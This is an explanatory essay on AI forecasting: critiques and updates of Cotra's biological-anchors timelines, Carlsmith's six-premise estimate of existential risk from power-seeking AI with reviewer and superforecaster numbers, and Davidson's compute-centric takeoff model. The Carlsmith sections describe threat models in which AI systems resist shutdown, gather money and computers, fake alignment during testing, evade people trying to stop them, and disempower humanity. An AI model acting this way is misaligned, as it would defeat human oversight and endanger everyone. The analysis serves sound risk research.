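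Yudkowsky had two main reasons. He did not believe that the amount of computation in evolution or in a brain could be used to estimate what an engineered system will need, because engineered systems work so differently. He also expected a change of approach that could not be modeled as a steady rate of algorithmic progress. For example, nobody could build an airplane in 1900 at any price, but many people could by 1920. He thought that if existing methods were not going to succeed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first.

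Karnofsky replied the same month. He thought most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made about how transformative AI would be developed and how closely overall timelines should follow the computation estimates. In a separate post, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed that the method had most of the specific weaknesses critics had named but still found it useful.

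Treating the forecast as an upper bound answers part of Yudkowsky's case. Scaling up the methods of 2020 is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, and a better method could only bring the date forward, so Epoch AI calls the date at which scaling becomes affordable a "soft upper bound". But this defence supports only the late end of the forecast. An upper bound is not evidence against AI arriving by 2030. Cotra's 8% probability of AI by 2030 depended on giving little weight to the anchors that require the least compute, so Yudkowsky's doubts about the anchors still apply to it in full.

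### Other disputes about the inputs

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, accepted the framework but disputed the numbers. In a review posted under the 2020 announcement, he called it the best thing anyone had written on AI timelines and compared it to using a climate model rather than extending a line on a temperature chart. He thought people should put their own inputs into the model, not average its result with other forecasts. Even someone who believed data was the real bottleneck could account for this by raising the compute requirement. His own inputs made the requirement substantially lower, and he worried that it would fall faster than Cotra expected. By 2022 his median for artificial general intelligence was 2027.

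The weight given to the lifetime anchor is one of the choices that can change the forecast substantially. Someone who treats the evolution anchor as a loose upper bound might spread 85% of their probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the largest training runs of 2020 and that anchor. Each order of magnitude would then get about 5%, and the lifetime range would get around 25%, five times Cotra's figure. Cotra's answer was that machines still need many more examples than people do to learn a comparable skill. Her dates and Kokotajlo's both depend on a judgment that the framework does not settle, about where in a range of 17 orders of magnitude the required training compute lies.

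David Roodman, one of Open Philanthropy's own reviewers, had raised a related problem before publication. His April 2020 review, later posted as *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, mainly questioned the draft's "ecumenical" mixing of several anchors. A weighted average is sensible if one of the hypotheses is likely to be right and nobody knows which, but if all of them are irrelevant, as Yudkowsky believed, averaging doesn't help and can make the result look more solid than it is.

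The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the forecast's complexity obscured how few numbers it depended on. If computing keeps getting cheaper indefinitely, any requirement eventually becomes affordable, even re-running evolution. On this view, the forecast amounted mostly to the assumption that Moore's law, the long fall in the price of computing power, would continue. Nostalgebraist also noted that Cotra had based her rate of algorithmic progress on one paper about image classifiers, and had said that she spent less time on this than on any other main component.

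Two years after the draft, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, made a more technical criticism. Cotra had given the requirement a very wide distribution but had used fixed numbers for the price trend and the rate of algorithmic progress. Hobbhahn argued that this made the model overconfident, and he expected algorithms to improve faster than she had assumed.

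### Cotra's update in 2022

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median forecast from about 2050 to about 2040.

| | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | about 8% (model) | 15% |
| By 2036 | 15% | 35% |
| Median | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| By 2050 | about 50% | 60% |

Raising the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds. To justify that change, the evidence and arguments of those two years would have to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

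Cotra listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for what would count as transformative. She had previously imagined a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, above all scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could speed up the rest. If human researchers alone needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, and these systems made them ten times faster, it would take one year.

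This also led her to give more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that training would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to the size of a brain. She had expected long horizons mainly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, and she had seen little sign of that happening without a lot of compute. But a coding model might speed up AI research without that ability, because there is a huge amount of code to train on and code records most of the reasoning behind it.

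Several smaller changes pointed in the same direction:

- Profitable AI products would attract more investment in chips and algorithms, so progress could run ahead of past trends.
- Deep learning had not "hit a wall" in the two years since the draft.
- Models had improved on some benchmarks faster than professional forecasters predicted.
- She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. At 3.6 times a year, a correction of this size is worth less than two years.

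Some evidence suggested a later date. Cotra was surprised that companies had not built more useful products on language models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study had also found that the best amount of training data rises in proportion to the number of parameters, which is faster than she had assumed. In her framework, this meant more computation and a later date. Some readers found that perverse, since the study had shown developers how to get better results for the same money. The result follows from her method, which fixes the model's size by analogy with the brain and then estimates how much data it needs.

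Readers also questioned the shape of the new forecast, which implied a chance of almost 4% a year in the late 2030s but only 1% a year in the 2040s. Cotra defended the general pattern, arguing that spending was rising quickly from a low base and could not keep rising that way for decades, so the yearly chance should be highest during the boom. One reader replied that this would require a lot of confidence that the boom would end around 2040.

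She admitted that psychology also affected such numbers. A large revision makes the original forecast look less reasonable, which is a reason to revise it too slowly. On the other hand, most of her friends expected AI soon, and shorter timelines made her own career choices look better.

### Assumed and actual growth

Cotra's median date is still decades away, so nobody can score it yet, but there are now several years of data to compare her inputs with. In 2025 John Crox assessed a 2023 model by Davidson that extends Cotra's framework to include AI's contribution to AI research. He compared the model's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and with AI companies' plans. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, applied Crox's results to Cotra's draft.

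Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI put the growth at 10.7-fold. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches the forecasters' total only by coincidence, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. Both forecasters had come close on spending and the price of computation. Their large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which they had assumed would grow about 30% a year but which grew about 200%. They had also left out the lengthening of training runs, which was a smaller factor.

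Correcting this one input raises total growth from 3.6 to about 8.3 times a year. In the simplified example, the gap then closes in 12 years instead of 20. Correcting every input shortens that to 11. Crox put all of Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which gave a date of 2030 for artificial general intelligence.

The mistake goes back to the paper that Nostalgebraist had singled out, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to match an early image classifier called AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. It halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model because researchers couldn't optimise it directly, as they can a narrow task with a clear benchmark, and because it might need progress on several problems at once. Her caution explains part of the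 error, but even the unadjusted rate was far below 3.0. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019, and Alexander points to later research showing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already found most of the gains.

Newer evidence was available by the time of the 2022 update. A reader asked Cotra whether she still used a doubling time of two and a half years, and mentioned that Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI thought recent data suggested one year. None of the reasons she listed for moving to an earlier date was a direct correction of that rate. She moved mainly because she had changed her mind about what AI would have to do, so it is harder to attribute the whole error to a single wrong number.

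### The argument over the verdict

Alexander judges the draft favorably. In his view, Cotra was right that AI would advance mainly through larger training runs and that people could measure progress in effective compute, and the change of approach Yudkowsky described has not happened. He argues that the strange anchors did little harm because the high and low ones roughly cancel out. Keeping only the medium-horizon network anchor barely changes the result. But he thinks Yudkowsky reached the better overall conclusion, that AI would come before 2050 through either existing methods or new ones, and the existing methods have turned out to be fast.

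Critics of this verdict do not accept cancellation as a defence. If a method produces an anchor made up almost entirely of the nervous systems of worms, they say, there is no reason to trust the anchors in the middle either. They also think the approach did change in 2024, when developers found that models give much better answers when they use more computation to reason before replying. Cotra's model counts only the computation used in training. Alexander considers the 2024 change interesting but too small to explain the error, and others add that extra reasoning soon becomes expensive.

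The evidence on horizons is indirect. Alexander rejects the shortest horizons using measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. He says AI systems in early 2026 could do tasks that take people hours and were close to managing tasks that take a day. But task length is different from Cotra's horizon, which is about how much experience each training example requires. A model might learn from short examples and still manage long tasks, and Cotra had thought this was possible.

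Growth at 10.7 times a year allows a rough test of the lifetime anchor, which requires the least compute. At that rate, effective compute passed the anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP in about 2024, but the world economy has not started to double every two and a half years. This gives some support to Cotra's low weight for that anchor. It does not yet test the medium-horizon figure, on which the 2030 date depends. The 2030 date also agrees with what many forecasters now believe for other reasons, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than an event would be.

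Later forecasters still estimate when effective compute will reach a required level, as Cotra did, but they set that level differently. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, bases it on METR's measurements of what AI systems can do, with no reference to brains or evolution.

### What the forecast meant for a funder in 2020

In his lay summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky wrote that he found the draft's forecast the most informative, though he saw its complexity and many assumptions as drawbacks. He also described it as the largest influence on his timelines apart from other people's opinions.

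A median of 2050 is a reason for a funder to be patient and make slow investments, while a 15% chance of arrival by 2036 is a reason to make grants that could help quickly. A funder can act on that 15% chance without knowing whether the median is 2050 or 2090.

On Cotra's figures, a grant that helps only if transformative AI arrives by 2036 has a 15% chance of being useful. A grant that takes until 2036 to produce results, but helps if transformative AI arrives at any time between then and 2100, has about a 63% chance. By this crude comparison, the first grant has to do about four times as much good per dollar to be worth choosing. That is possible, because few people were working on the problem in 2020 and a donor could still make the slower grant a few years later. But it depends on the available projects, which can't be assessed with a timelines model.

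The forecast's 15% probability by 2036 was a little above the 10% that Karnofsky had adopted in 2016. It was at the low end of what Cotra considered a plausible case for AI within 10 to 20 years, so it supported Open Philanthropy's existing commitment without giving a strong reason to speed it up. Yudkowsky's later criticism that long timelines misled the funder is mainly about the median. If Cotra had used the growth rates that followed, both the median and the 2036 probability would have supported moving urgently.

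Cotra's 2022 revision more than doubled her estimate of the chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. She wrote that in theory this should shift money toward AI from areas such as biosecurity. The revision did not change the AI budget, because Open Philanthropy already wanted to spend more on AI than its staff had the capacity to find and evaluate grants for.

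## The report on power-seeking AI

An early date for transformative AI matters more to a funder if the technology could also cause a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, examined one way this might happen, in which people build AI systems more capable than themselves and permanently lose control of them. He estimated about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, meaning, loosely, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could realistically be.

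Carlsmith chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. His figure leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to gain power over others, so it is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

### Which systems might seek power, and why

Carlsmith limited the argument to AI systems with three properties, which he abbreviated to "APS" (advanced, planning, strategically aware):

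- Advanced capability means that the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world.

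AlphaGo makes plans, but its model of the world covers only the Go board. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't count as a planner unless it chooses its output in order to bring something about. Carlsmith suggested a rough test for strategic awareness. The system should be able to work out, about as well as a person could, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off, and use the answers in its plans. The definition doesn't require human-level ability at everything, or a single fixed goal.

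Carlsmith used "power" to mean whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. A system that develops drugs and a system that increases a company's sales have different goals, but both would do better with more money and more computers, and neither would achieve much after someone switched it off. A system that can plan and understands this has a reason to gather resources and resist shutdown, even if its makers never gave it power as a goal. Writers on AI risk call this idea instrumental convergence.

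Carlsmith thought this made AI different from other dangerous technologies. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread, and it can't outwit the people containing it. A faulty AI system that doesn't seek power can also do a lot of harm, but people have a good chance of noticing the problem and fixing it.

The argument shows that a system would have a reason to seek power, but not that it would act on that reason. People would also benefit from more power, but the philosopher Ben Levinstein, who reviewed the report, noted that they aren't especially power-seeking. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, was sceptical of the hypothesis as Carlsmith stated it.

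### The six premises

Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six premises. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier premises are true, and the last column gives the product of the probabilities so far.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines: it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
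| Alignment difficulty: it is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| High-impact failures: some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment: this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: the loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

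Carlsmith based the timelines figure on his colleagues' forecasts, expert opinion and his own judgment. He had doubts about incentives because many jobs, such as translating languages or classifying proteins, don't seem to need a strategic planner, and an economy might automate most of its work with collections of specialised systems. Still, he thought it more likely that planning would be useful for many tasks, or would emerge as a by-product of making systems more sophisticated.

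Carlsmith found alignment difficulty much harder to judge. In machine learning, developers search for a system that scores well on some measurable test, without directly controlling or understanding its objectives. He expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the circumstances it will encounter, and they can limit its abilities and monitor it. The premise also requires the dangerous systems to look attractive to deploy, and a system that misbehaves in testing usually won't.

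A system might pass the tests by pretending to be better aligned than it is. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which reworks Carlsmith's premises, lists the relevant precondition that some systems must know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith considered such deception possible but fairly specific, and he expected people to be looking out for it. Companies might also deploy a system they know to be risky because a competitor is about to do the same.

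A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expected a good number of smaller "warning shots" before damage on that scale, and thought they would give companies and governments strong reasons to respond. But he also expected that many organisations, some of them careless, would be able to deploy these systems, and he was pessimistic about international coordination.

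Disempowering humanity would be another large step beyond that level of damage. A system would have to hide from people trying to stop it, get computers and money, and find humans or machines to do physical work for it, and it could fail at any of these. People could also recall products, pass laws or ban whole classes of system, much as nuclear accidents had led countries such as the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Carlsmith thought such corrections might fail if AI capabilities rose very quickly, or if safe systems cost so much more than risky ones that cautious developers fell behind.

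He hadn't thought much about the last premise. It could be false if the AI systems created a good future themselves. But he didn't expect greater intelligence to lead to better goals, any more than he would expect a program built to lose at chess to conclude that it should win as it got smarter.

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit every premise.

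### How easily the number moves

Changing the probability of any premise changes the result in proportion. If disempowerment is 80% likely instead of 40%, the result doubles to 10.3%. If the probability for alignment difficulty also rises to 75%, the result is 19%. Keeping Carlsmith's other estimates but putting the timelines premise at 25% gives 2%.

Timelines can't raise the estimate very far. If APS systems are certain to be feasible by 2070, the total is only 7.9%, and if strong incentives to build them are also certain, it is 9.9%. So a reader who now regards both premises as settled, but hasn't changed their mind about the rest of the argument, should put the risk at about 10%. To reach 50% or more, they would have to be much more pessimistic about both alignment and people's ability to recover from failures, because raising only one of those two premises to 100% would bring the total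 to about 25%.

Carlsmith did his own version of this exercise. With low and high values for the premises, he got totals between about 1% and 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He had more general doubts too, because detailed stories about the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed these issues with were friends and colleagues already worried about AI.

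In May 2022 he added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. He gave no reasons in the note, but had hinted at one in an earlier exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research group that Yudkowsky founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares argued that an AI system capable of a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to capable of killing everyone, so few disasters would cause that much damage and leave survivors. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic and had been thinking about revising the disempowerment premise to link the two outcomes more closely. Doubling the probability of that premise alone would raise his estimate above 10%, though there is no way to tell whether he did this.

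Soares also expected people to waste any warning they got. He described COVID-19 as a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example "fairly compelling", but pointed to the strong reaction to much smaller nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He thought that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, the world would respond with research bans and even threats of war. Soares conceded that this might be enough to change attitudes, but thought it unlikely that an AI would be dangerous enough to kill 50 million people and no more dangerous than that.

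### The outside reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the report and give their own probabilities. The questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, explained that even rough numbers were more useful than words like "plausible" or "unlikely". Twelve reviewers gave overall estimates, which ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. The median was about 3%, slightly below Carlsmith's figure.

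The philosopher David Thorstad gave the lowest answer and Soares the highest. The table shows Thorstad's answer and five of the others'. Eli Lifland is a forecaster who later worked with Kokotajlo on *AI 2027*, and Christian Tarsney and David Wallace are philosophers.

| Reviewer | Timelines | Alignment difficulty | Disempowerment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |
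| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad thought APS systems were more likely to be feasible than Carlsmith did. But he was far more optimistic than Carlsmith, because he wanted a better positive argument that such systems would seek power and doubted that humanity's loss of power would be permanent. Wallace suspected that nobody would work out how to build an APS system without also learning a lot about its goals. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select for systems that don't seek power.

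Some of the reviewers' forecasts have changed a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave only a 25% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, and put the overall risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. He later wrote *Situational Awareness*, which predicts artificial general intelligence by 2027. Under Carlsmith's formula, raising the 25% to 100% would only increase Aschenbrenner's total to about 2%. His optimism depended more on people's ability to correct misbehaving systems using other AI systems, cybersecurity and control over computing power. He also thought the values of any uncorrected systems would probably be only slightly wrong, and might even be better than human ones.

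Open Philanthropy had chosen thoughtful reviewers and given them the same long document, and their estimates still differed by more than six orders of magnitude. Such a wide spread makes the median a poor guide to what a new reader should believe. The reviews were more useful for finding where the reviewers disagreed. Their highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about ten on timelines and by a factor of 800 on alignment difficulty.

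### The superforecasters

The company Good Judgment later ran a project that asked superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, to assess the premises. The Future Fund had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) describes the method and results.

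The forecasters, some of whom were also AI experts, first read the report and individually answered nearly the same questionnaire as the earlier reviewers. They could then question each other's reasoning and change their answers on a shared platform, and other superforecasters added their judgments. After a last round of revisions in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of everyone's most recent forecasts.

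| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Multiplying their first four medians gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster from power-seeking AI, close to his 14%. They disagreed more about whether such a disaster would end in existential catastrophe. He gave this a 38% chance, while their medians imply 2%.

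Part of that gap concerns values. Carlsmith thinks that whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe is mostly an ethical question, so a good forecasting record is less relevant to it. But even if the superforecasters had accepted his 95% probability for that premise, the product of their answers would still be 0.5%.

Some of their other answers are hard to reconcile. They gave APS systems an 80% chance by 2070 but artificial general intelligence only 40%. The definitions differ, though Carlsmith wasn't sure they differed enough to explain the gap. If artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070, they saw a 6% chance that it would get out of control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. So their 1% may be low partly because it only covers the period to 2070.

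Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, their record was less proven on questions this far ahead, and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people worrying less than he did. But he admitted that higher forecasts would have made him more confident, so to be consistent, he had to become at least a little less confident after lower ones. He also recognised that superforecasters may be good mainly at weighing considerations, a skill that might not show in their written arguments.

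He compared himself to the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, who still disagreed with superforecasters about extinction risks after long discussion. The specialists know more about the subject, but people who already fear a technology are more likely to specialise in its dangers.

### Whether multiplying stages biases the answer

Yudkowsky called Carlsmith's 5% estimate a "blatant Multiple Stage Fallacy" in his 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The fallacy is to break a claim into many steps, give each a moderate probability, and treat the small product as a good estimate of the claim's probability.

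Soares had made the same objection in 2021. He argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each about 50%, so an argument with n steps will get a probability of around 1 in 2^n. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it mostly reflected the multi-step format.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid because the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Errors arise when a catastrophe can happen without one of the steps, or when people don't fully imagine that the earlier steps have already come true.

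Suppose there is a 50% chance that the world handles AI badly. In that case, alignment problems, huge damage and disempowerment each have a 90% chance of happening. If the world handles AI well, each has a 10% chance. Overall, each is 50% likely. The chance of all three is 36.5%, rather than the 12.5% that comes from multiplying the three 50% figures, because the first failure is strong evidence that the world is handling AI badly. Taking this into account, the probabilities are 50% for alignment problems, 82% for huge damage given alignment problems, and 89% for disempowerment given both.

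Carlsmith had anticipated the problem and included a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. It also came to about 5%, though he admitted he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also restated the argument positively, asking how likely people were to avoid each failure. Soares replied that this didn't help, because survival then requires only one premise to fail, and moderate uncertainty about each makes survival look likely.

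Soares thought Carlsmith should also consider an argument in which several things have to go right for humanity to survive. In his example, survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research community. If these conditions had probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, survival would be only 22.5% likely. He used these numbers as an illustration, not as his own estimates.

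Carlsmith answered that some claims do depend on many things happening together, such as a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. He said the skill is in finding the steps a claim actually has. He thought "AI arrives", "alignment is hard" and "people fail to cope" were separate steps that any version of the argument needed. He pointed out that people might survive without all three of Soares's conditions. But he agreed that a common cause, such as a very fast takeoff or general incompetence, could link the later premises, and said he wanted to think more about it.

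A few of the reviewers' answers allow a rough check of this objection. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall. Soares's multiply to 69%, compared with 77% from his three-step version, and he suspected that both were too low. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, while their direct estimate was 1%, though the product of a group's medians doesn't have to match its median estimate. In all three cases the product is lower, as the objection predicts. But multiplying Carlsmith's figure by five, the largest of these differences, would only raise it to about 25%. Soares got 69% from the same six steps that gave Carlsmith 5%, so most of their disagreement is about the premises.

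In *epistemic advantages of working as a moderate*, a 2025 discussion on LessWrong, Yudkowsky also objected to one of the premises, saying that Carlsmith had given only an 80% chance that anyone would even try to build agentic AI. Another participant pointed out that the premise concerns strong incentives to build systems that meet the full APS definition, and Yudkowsky accepted the correction. The same participant still thought that the report committed the fallacy and was wrong in important ways. Raising the premise's probability from 80% to 100% increases the total only from 5.1% to 6.4%.

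### What a 5% risk means for a funder

Suppose the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people, and a $1 billion programme could reduce the risk by one hundredth of its size. If the risk is 5%, the programme lowers it by 0.05 percentage points and saves four million lives on average, at $250 each. If the risk is 10%, the cost is $125 per life. At the superforecasters' 1%, it is $1,250, and at Garfinkel's 0.4%, it is about $3,100. A funder would consider all of these good value, even without counting future generations. At Thorstad's estimate, saving a life would cost over $60 million.

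The one-hundredth is a guess, and the answer depends on it just as much. If $1 billion reduced the risk by only one part in 10,000, each life saved would cost $25,000 even at a 5% risk. Carlsmith deliberately didn't discuss what could be done to lower the risk or how that work compared with other causes. His report therefore supports a large AI programme if there is useful work to fund, and whether such work exists matters more than whether the risk is 5% or 10%.

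The report is even less useful for deciding how fast to spend. Raising the risk estimate from 5% to 10% doubles the value of a safety grant, whether it is made this year or ten years from now. A higher estimate could justify moving money to AI from other causes, but choosing between spending now and spending later requires a view of when the danger will come, and only the timelines premise in Carlsmith's argument bears on this. A 5% risk by 2070 could fall mostly in the 2030s or mostly in the 2060s.

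### Its standing inside Open Philanthropy

Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk for about five years when Carlsmith released his draft, so the report can't be why the organization entered the field. Karnofsky and Berger had given him comments at earlier stages. In their review of 2021, they listed the draft among the year's published research but didn't adopt its estimate.

People inside and outside Open Philanthropy disagree about how well Carlsmith's report represented the organisation's views and how much influence it had. Yudkowsky recalls staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the organisation's view, and he believes that this view controlled its funding. One person with some inside knowledge, replying to his 2025 post, agreed that about a 10% chance of "utter AI ruin" was a fair summary of what Open Philanthropy believed around 2020. Another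 had considered Carlsmith's paper "silly at the time" and thought that most of the staff working on grants motivated by AI risk had higher estimates of the chance of an AI takeover. A third doubted that the report had been particularly influential. In the LessWrong discussion about moderates, one participant called it unrepresentative of Open Philanthropy, unlike Cotra's timelines report.

These are recollections from several years later, when 5% had come to look low to many people in the field, and anyone close to the organisation had a reason to play the number down. But some evidence from the time supports them. Carlsmith doubled his estimate within about a year. Open Philanthropy's list of staff writings also includes a 2022 essay in which Cotra argued that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced ahead using the most straightforward methods. Her claim depends on that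 condition, so it can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's total, but it is far more pessimistic than his figures for alignment difficulty and the steps that follow it.

If most of the grantmakers did hold higher estimates, a published figure of 5% gave them no new reason to spend more, though it could still have helped persuade people outside Open Philanthropy. The person who doubted the report's influence also suggested that Open Philanthropy may have aimed some of this work at convincing sceptics that its concern about AI was legitimate, and that with better luck this might have brought in other billionaires.

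## The compute-centric model of AI takeoff

Carlsmith thought people might fail to correct dangerous AI systems if AI capabilities rose very quickly. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) estimated how quickly they would rise by asking how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. His median estimate was about three years.

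How long takeoff lasts matters to a funder, as well as when it starts. In the full-length *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson explains that a slow takeoff gives people more warning and more time to do safety research on systems that closely resemble the dangerous ones. It also lets AI progress spread, so that a single developer is less likely to get far ahead. If takeoff lasts only three years, work that takes longer, such as building a research field, has to begin before takeoff, while AI is still doing little of the world's work.

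### What counts as 20%

Davidson's cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything the brain does in a physical job. For a plumber, working out why a pipe is leaking counts, but physically repairing it doesn't. He weighted each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

By Davidson's definition, AI can "readily automate" a task if employers could profitably reorganise the work around AI within a year and there are enough computers to replace everyone doing the task. World output was about $100 trillion a year and workers received about half of it, so automating 20% of their work would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year. Davidson chose 20% because a single success such as self-driving vehicles might account for 5%, while at 50% AI would already be transforming the economy. He thought the AI of the time could readily automate less than 1%.

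### The gap in training compute

Like Cotra, Davidson measured the training requirement in FLOP, assuming 2020 algorithms. He raised her requirements tenfold because automating all cognitive work is a more demanding target than hers. His best guess was 10^36 FLOP.

He then estimated how much less it would take to reach the 20% threshold. He called the difference the "effective FLOP gap" and put it at four orders of magnitude, so AI could do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP. The evidence was weak and pointed in different directions:

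- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times larger than GPT-2's. Davidson guessed that it might take two more improvements of that size to cross the gap, which makes it about five orders of magnitude.
- Among people, a 10% larger brain goes with about five extra IQ points. Davidson extended this "heroically" to a brain ten times larger, which would gain 120 points and probably cross the gap. An AI model ten times larger might need 100 times as much training, or two orders of magnitude.
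- If AI can learn the easiest 20% of tasks from examples lasting seconds but needs examples lasting months for the rest, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.
- Employers may find it hard to hand over only part of a job. In that case, AI that can readily do 20% of tasks is already close to doing them all, and the gap is small.

He considered anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

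### Growth from investment

To find how quickly developers would cross the gap, Davidson multiplied three quantities:

Effective compute in the largest training run = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of its three factors. Davidson assumed that investors would "wake up" to AI's potential once it could automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run would then triple every year until it reached a limit, and world spending on AI computation would double every three years.

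Software and hardware improve through research, which has diminishing returns. If R is all the research done so far and S is the quality of software, both set to 1 at the start, then:

S = R^r

Davidson used past data to estimate that r is about 1.25 for software and 5 for hardware. If total software research grows by 25% a year, software improves by about 31% a year. For software to become twice as good, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/1.25), or 1.74. Each doubling therefore takes 1.74 times as much new research as the one before, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. Hardware has much better returns, but its total research has built up over decades, so a surge in yearly spending increases that total only gradually.

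Together these trends raise effective compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, and the rate falls to 0.4 when the share of chips reaches its limit. At an average of 0.5, crossing a gap of four orders of magnitude takes eight years. This calculation assumes that people use the AI systems only for demonstrations.

### Growth from partial automation

In reality, people would use the systems to do research and to enlarge the economy that pays for it. Davidson represented this with a standard formula from growth economics, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

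Y = (average of y^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is total output and y is the amount of work done on each task. ρ measures how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. At ρ = 1, different kinds of work are perfect substitutes. When ρ is negative, output depends heavily on whichever kind is scarcest. Davidson's best guess for ρ was −0.5.

If AI automates a share x of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, and each remaining task gets 1/(1−x) times as much labour. If AI does only as much work on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, total output rises by the same factor. If AI does unlimited work on its tasks, output rises by a factor of 1/(1−x)^(1−1/ρ), which is 1/(1−x)^3 when ρ is −0.5.

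| Share of tasks automated | Smallest increase in output | Largest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Even with unlimited AI workers, automating half the tasks can't raise output more than eightfold, because people still have to do the other half. The largest gains come when AI can do nearly all the tasks.

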